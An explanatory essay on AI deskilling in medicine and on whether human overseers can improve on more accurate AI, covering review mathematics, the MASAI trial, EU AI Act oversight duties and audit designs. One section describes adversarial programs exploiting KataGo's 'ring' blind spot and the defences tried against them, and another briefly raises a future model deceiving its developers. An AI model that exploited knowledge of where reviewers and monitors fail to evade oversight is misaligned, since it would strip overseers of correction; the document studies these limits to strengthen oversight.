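Effort could drop much faster than skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) compared people who had AI help with reading-comprehension problems and people who had none. When the researchers removed the AI, its former users solved 76 percent of the last three problems, compared with 89 percent in the control group, and skipped more of them. A single session is too short to lose the ability to read, so the former users had probably become less willing to work at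 a problem. The study had only 168 participants, and they weren't experts, but a similar loss of motivation could appear in doctors within three months.

People may not notice that they do worse without AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a board game with or without an AI assistant, and then all played without it. Those who had used the assistant had no reliable advantage in the unassisted game, yet they rated their own success in it higher than those who hadn't. Among the assistant users, those who did better with help tended to do worse alone. This is only a correlation, and weaker players may have relied on the assistant more.

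The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the AI was removed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* warns that it will also affect hospital data, because clinicians get more support on harder cases. Researchers would need to compare each clinician's results on similar cases without AI, before and after a period of using it.

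### Trainees who learn with AI from the start

While experienced doctors can lose a skill, trainees may never acquire it, which *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls "never-skilling". AI may spare trainees the effort of working out a diagnosis themselves in the years when they would otherwise learn how.

Evidence from programming supports the worry. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to an AI assistant didn't work significantly faster. They later understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those without it, especially if they had used the assistant passively.

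The medical studies so far are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. Each had performed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. In their first 1,000 examinations afterwards, all without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also had a higher detection rate for sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to overlook (12.5 against 7.1 percent).

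The researchers report a confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points for the difference in adenoma detection. The interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it accounts for the 6,000 patients but hardly for there being only six doctors. Detection rates among trainees ranged from 14 to 36 percent in research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite. If individual rates typically vary by 5 points around the average, two groups of three trainees would often differ by 4 points or more by chance. The researchers also used old records and hadn't randomly assigned the trainees to groups.

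The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial didn't get worse after using AI either. But they had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase.

Two smaller studies used AI only for teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes an experiment in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, residents who practised with AI averaged 52, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They continued to outperform the control group in three tests without the guidance.

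The type of help probably explains much of the contrast with the programmers. An assistant that writes code can do the whole exercise, but a trainee who sees a box around a polyp or a line to follow still has to handle the instrument. The AI's marks can also work as feedback if the trainee looks first. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who were told how much thinking they were handing over to an AI did about as well on a later unaided test as people who had never had AI. So careful use prevented the loss of skill in that experiment, but had no advantage over working alone.

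Go professionals got better at playing unaided, but they study with AI between tournaments and then have to play without it. The AI-trained endoscopists in Orzeszko and colleagues' study similarly went on to perform 1,000 examinations on their own. None of these studies followed trainees whose hospital kept using AI for every patient after their training.

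## What human oversight can do when the overseer is the weaker judge

A hospital that uses AI for every patient usually still wants a doctor to be responsible for the results. This is known in laws and company policies as human oversight, and many of them rely on the overseer to recognize when the AI is wrong, which is hard for a doctor who makes more mistakes than the AI does.

Oversight covers several jobs, which differ in how much they require the overseer to be a better judge than the AI. A radiologist may correct an AI system's answer on a single scan. A hospital's technical staff may notice that the system has started to miss fractures more often. A hospital board or a regulator may allow doctors to use it for adults but not for children.

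### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Suppose an AI is right with probability p. A reviewer checks every answer, corrects a share c of the AI's errors and spoils a share f of its right answers. After the review, the share of right answers is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil, so that (1 − p)c is greater than pf. Rearranged, the condition is

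c / f > p / (1 − p)

The right side is the odds that the AI is correct, which rise steeply as the AI improves. The last column of the table assumes a reviewer who corrects 60 percent of the errors.

| AI's accuracy | AI errors in 10,000 answers | c/f must exceed | Right answers the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 4 | 1,200 of 8,000 (15%) |
| 95% | 500 | 19 | 300 of 9,500 (3.2%) |
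| 99% | 100 | 99 | 60 of 9,900 (0.6%) |
| 99.9% | 10 | 999 | 6 of 9,990 (0.06%) |

Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If she works through every case herself and always uses her own answer, c is 0.8 and f is 0.2. The ratio is 4, so she lowers the accuracy of an AI that is right 95 percent of the time. A reviewer who works this way improves the results only if she is more accurate than the AI.

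A weaker judge can still help by overriding the AI only on strong evidence, for example when she sees that the software has received the wrong patient's scan. She needs to be right more often than the AI only in the cases where she overrides it.

This gets harder as AI improves, partly because the required ratio rises. The remaining errors are also likely to be less obvious, and they are rarer, which makes people more likely to miss them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers in their daily work, where cancer is rare, but only 12 percent of them in a session where half the women had it.

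People who search for rare things usually raise fewer false alarms too. So f may fall along with c, and the ratio won't necessarily get worse, but a reviewer who hardly ever overrides the AI has little effect, good or bad.

The dermatologists and other physicians who worked with CORA, an AI system that answered multiple-choice questions, did not meet the condition. According to counts published by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept a right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 644 cases where it was right. The first rate is about 3.5 times the second, but at CORA's accuracy of 87.5 percent it needed to be more than 7 times as high.

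An AI's accuracy also varies from case to case, and a reviewer can help more where it is low. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of the radiology company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30 percent of scans in which the patient moved. On those scans, the reviewer's ratio has to exceed only 2.3.

The condition counts all errors as equally bad. If correcting an error does k times as much good as spoiling a right answer does harm, the ratio needs to exceed only p / [k(1 − p)]. This adjustment matters a great deal in cancer screening.

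### What experiments with human–AI pairs found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis of experiments on people working with AI. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

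The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with AI help 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 percent and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90.

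The designer Josh Clark concludes in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024) that "poor performers make poor supervisors." That fits the review condition, since people who are right on 55 percent of hotel reviews have little chance of picking out an AI's errors. But people with AI help still did much better than people without it. A hospital that can't let software decide alone, for legal or other reasons, gains from giving doctors access to it, even if they do worse with it than the software would alone.

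The shortfall may also be slightly exaggerated. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each human-AI combination with the higher of the human's and the AI's solo scores, and luck tends to inflate the higher score when the two are close. Many of the participants were laypeople who had little time to learn where the AI was weak. The synthesis also found more promising results for creating content than for making decisions, a difference MIT Sloan highlights in its account of the work. But only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creating content.

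Even with newer AI, people who use it to make decisions still tend to do worse than the AI alone. In the 2026 trial with difficult kidney cases, GPT-5 alone beat the physicians who could consult it by almost 20 points.

People can contribute to a decision without making the final call. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled answers from several people and several AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI made different errors. The answers were combined by a rule, so nobody had to decide when to believe the AI.

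Whether human review improves on the AI can depend on the number of reviewers. Suppose three experts, each right 80 percent of the time, check an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, and override it only if all three disagree with it. If everyone's errors are independent, the experts correct 0.8³, or 51 percent, of the AI's errors and spoil 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of its right answers. The ratio of these rates is 64, well above the 19 needed to break even, and accuracy rises to 96.8 percent. With two experts, the ratio would be only 16, and review would slightly reduce accuracy. Real experts share many of their errors with each other and with the AI, so the benefit would be smaller and could disappear.

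### Letting AI decide who reads a mammogram

Before AI, breast screening in Sweden and much of Europe already had two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms were worth reading twice. A commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

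Radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent compared with reading every scan twice, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This implies that only about 12 percent of the scans got a second reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse than screening without AI, measured mainly by the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. There were 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial narrowly passed its test, but because the confidence interval includes an increase, the results don't establish the headline claim that AI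 "cuts" these cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, is clearer:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

Radiologists detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. They correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups.

Sensitivity can rise without much benefit to patients if the extra cancers found would never have caused harm. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless.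 This makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless.

MASAI doesn't show that a radiologist improves on the software, because no women had their mammograms read by AI alone. Simple accuracy would be the wrong test of improvement anyway, because it counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad. Suppose the software clears a group of women, of whom 1 in 1,000 has cancer. Its accuracy on them is 99.9 percent, so a radiologist who reviews them raises accuracy only if the share of cancers caught is more than 999 times the share of healthy women recalled for more tests. A radiologist who recalls 1.5 percent of healthy women can't get that ratio above 67, even by catching every cancer. But if a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall, a ratio of 10 is enough, and the radiologist has to catch only 15 percent of the cancers the software missed.

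In Agarwal and colleagues' calculations for chest X-rays, AI would have decided many cases without a reader. In the MASAI trial, a reader still examined every woman's mammogram, yet the reading work fell by almost half. The trial also tested the whole arrangement on real patients, so its results reflect any automation bias the AI's marks may have caused.

### Finding a superhuman program's blind spots

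Noticing that a system fails in general depends less on judging single cases well. In Go, for example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though amateurs can beat the attacker.

The attacker builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a large ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. A professional who relied on KataGo's estimate would get no warning.

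People can learn the tactic. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used similar tactics against several other leading programs.

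People who are far weaker than KataGo could show that it has a serious flaw. They found it with a program that deliberately searched for ways to make KataGo lose, not by watching it play. The search used up to 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. Players and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Rings of this kind are rare in normal play.

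KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers. In the table, the defending program could search 65,536 positions before each move. KataGo needs about 64 to play better than the best people, while the program in the last row needs about 32,768 to match them.

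| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on hand-written ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used a version of the ring. People find the variations similar and no harder to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. An attack using this weakness won 91 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at a lower search setting.

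The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 percent of its games against the network from the nine-round defence when the network searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. The newer networks are also harder for people to beat. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, includes a game from March 2024 in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network, but the network could barely search. Defending against a known attack takes few resources and works well, but an overseer who has seen the developers repair one flaw still has little reason to think no others remain.

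Go suits this kind of search for blind spots unusually well, because an attacker can play as many games as needed and the rules determine who won. Someone looking for blind spots in medical software needs scans with known diagnoses, and many of them if the failure is rare.

Gradual decline is easier to catch. Suppose software is normally right on 95 percent of cases, and a change of scanner reduces this to 90 percent. Each month the hospital establishes the right answer for 200 randomly chosen cases and investigates if the software got 16 or more wrong. This would raise a false alarm in about 4 percent of normal months and catch the decline in about 86 percent of months after the change. The staff who run this check don't have to read scans better than the software, but they need biopsies, later scans or some other source of right answers, and many X-ray findings have no such source.

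### Judging research that nobody can score

A hospital board can use trials like MASAI to decide whether to allow a screening program, even if nobody on the board can read a mammogram. It needs sound evidence about the program and a view of which risks are acceptable, and being better than a radiologist at spotting tumours wouldn't help with either.

Overseers have less evidence for decisions about the most advanced AI systems. Some risks, such as a future model deceiving its developers, have no outcomes to count yet. Overseers have to rely on safety research, and somebody has to judge which research is worth doing. If AI systems take over more of that research, they may have to make some of these judgements.

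*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can match researchers' judgement of research proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

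The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Other researchers agreed an estimated 77 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models, but it does show that they agreed with the researcher less often than other researchers did. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

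The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, although they had been instructed not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researcher on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 percent come from the same runs, it agreed on only about four of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Because this fault is so specific, it may be easy to train away.

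The human standard is less reliable than the 77 percent suggests. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other on 53 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68 percent by using only judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards across all levels of confidence. Keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores then raised agreement further. The test therefore covers the proposals on which experts are most likely to agree, and provides little evidence about the rest.

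People are probably still the better judges here. But if a model's judgement became better than the researchers', TASTE couldn't show it, because it would count every disagreement as the model's mistake. To find out who was right, somebody would have to carry out both proposals and see which produced more useful results. Even then, people might disagree about what counts as useful.

### What European law requires

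The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI. This category includes systems for hiring, policing and many other uses. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
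- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires organisations that use a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

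These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The original Act included medical devices in that second group.

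Article 14 covers both correcting single answers and noticing general failure. Its weakest part is the requirement on automation bias, because people who are aware of a bias can still be swayed by it. Physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in how to evaluate AI output still became less accurate when that output contained planted errors. The article also mentions only the risk of relying on AI too much, although radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment relied on it too little, giving its evidence about a quarter of the proper weight. An overseer who heeds the warning might override the AI more often, which usually makes the results worse when the AI is highly accurate.

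### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong people

Ben Green made the best-known case against rules that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide this oversight. The evidence he reviewed suggests that they mostly can't, because they struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's output and often override it in the wrong cases.

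Green's deeper worry is that a rule requiring human review can make a bad algorithm look acceptable without making it better. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the reviewer as a safeguard, and the company that sold it can do the same. When the algorithm harms someone, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little chance of preventing the harm.

Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead.

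Johann Laux accepts much of the diagnosis in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but draws a different conclusion. He argues that overseers, like elected officials, may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies deal with this by building distrust into their institutions, for example by having several people decide together and making them justify what they do. He thinks AI oversight can work the same way. The example of the three experts gives this some mathematical support, as long as the experts don't all make the same mistakes.

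Defenders of the AI Act can add that it doesn't leave safety to the overseer alone. Its other articles require developers to manage risks, reach suitable levels of accuracy and keep monitoring systems after selling them. Green's objection is strongest against rules that rely almost entirely on a reviewer.

Human review also has purposes besides accuracy. When an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person may know something that isn't in the algorithm's data, such as that the agency mixed up two files. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest many fully automated decisions before a human. A reviewer who listens and has the authority to reopen the case can be useful even if they would be less accurate than the algorithm on the average file.

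None of these replies satisfies Green's demand for evidence, which seems reasonable and often affordable to meet. The MASAI trial provided such evidence by comparing entire screening procedures, including the radiologists. Few organisations have done anything similar for the overseers they already employ.

### Designs that make review work better

Many guidelines suggest that experts record their own answer before they see the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this order didn't improve physicians' results, and it made the AI's opinion less independent. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had already received them, compared with 3 percent when the AI worked first.

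Answering first leaves a record of what the expert would have done alone, an advantage that the average scores don't capture. In the trial, physicians' scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's assessment and fell in 12. A hospital that kept such records, and later learned the right answers, could work out how often its doctors correct the AI and how often they make its answers worse. Without the first answer, it can't tell whether a doctor already agreed with the AI or gave in to it. Cases took about a minute longer on average when the physician went first, though that difference could be due to chance.

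Seeded errors test reviewers more directly. A hospital would occasionally show a wrong AI answer on a scan whose diagnosis it already knows, and record whether the reviewer noticed. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues shows that a hospital can slip test cases into daily work for months. It also shows that a separate test session full of cancers would have made the same radiologists look much more reliable than they were.

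Seeding can measure how well doctors catch AI errors, but nobody seems to have shown that it makes them better at catching real ones. If planted errors are too common, reviewers may start rejecting good answers. If they are too crude, reviewers learn to catch only crude ones, much as KataGo learned to handle only the ring positions it had practised. The hospital also has to make sure no planted error affects a patient's treatment.

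Regular work without AI mainly keeps a fallback available. The colonoscopy studies haven't established that AI causes a lasting loss of skill, so the case for it is precautionary. AI raised adenoma detection by about 4 percentage points in the American veterans' health system, so switching it off for one examination in ten would lower detection by about 0.4 points on average. Doctors may also need to choose carefully which skills they practise. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed instruments. For a radiologist, the equivalent might be deciding what a finding means, and practice at spotting findings wouldn't help with that.

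Hospitals can also audit how reviewers use the AI. Kottler suggests comparing how often a radiologist accepts the AI's results with how accurate the AI is. She would talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is only 95 percent accurate. This check is easy because it doesn't require knowing the right answer for each case, but it can single out the wrong person. On yes-or-no findings, a radiologist who correctly rejects one result in 100 ends up 96 percent accurate. A colleague who rejects five at random has an acceptance rate that matches the AI's accuracy, but ends up only about 90.5 percent accurate.

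An audit based on outcomes avoids this mistake. The hospital takes a random sample of cases, gets the right answers from biopsies or later scans, and counts how many of the AI's errors the reviewer corrected and how many of its right answers the reviewer changed to wrong ones. If the reviewer corrected more errors than they introduced, review is helping. If not, the hospital can change who reviews which cases, or stop reviewing some of them.

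Such an audit takes longer when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, a random sample needs about 5,000 cases to include 50 errors. Deliberately planting errors can show within weeks how many mistakes a reviewer catches, while a few hundred ordinary cases are enough for a rough estimate of how many right answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones.
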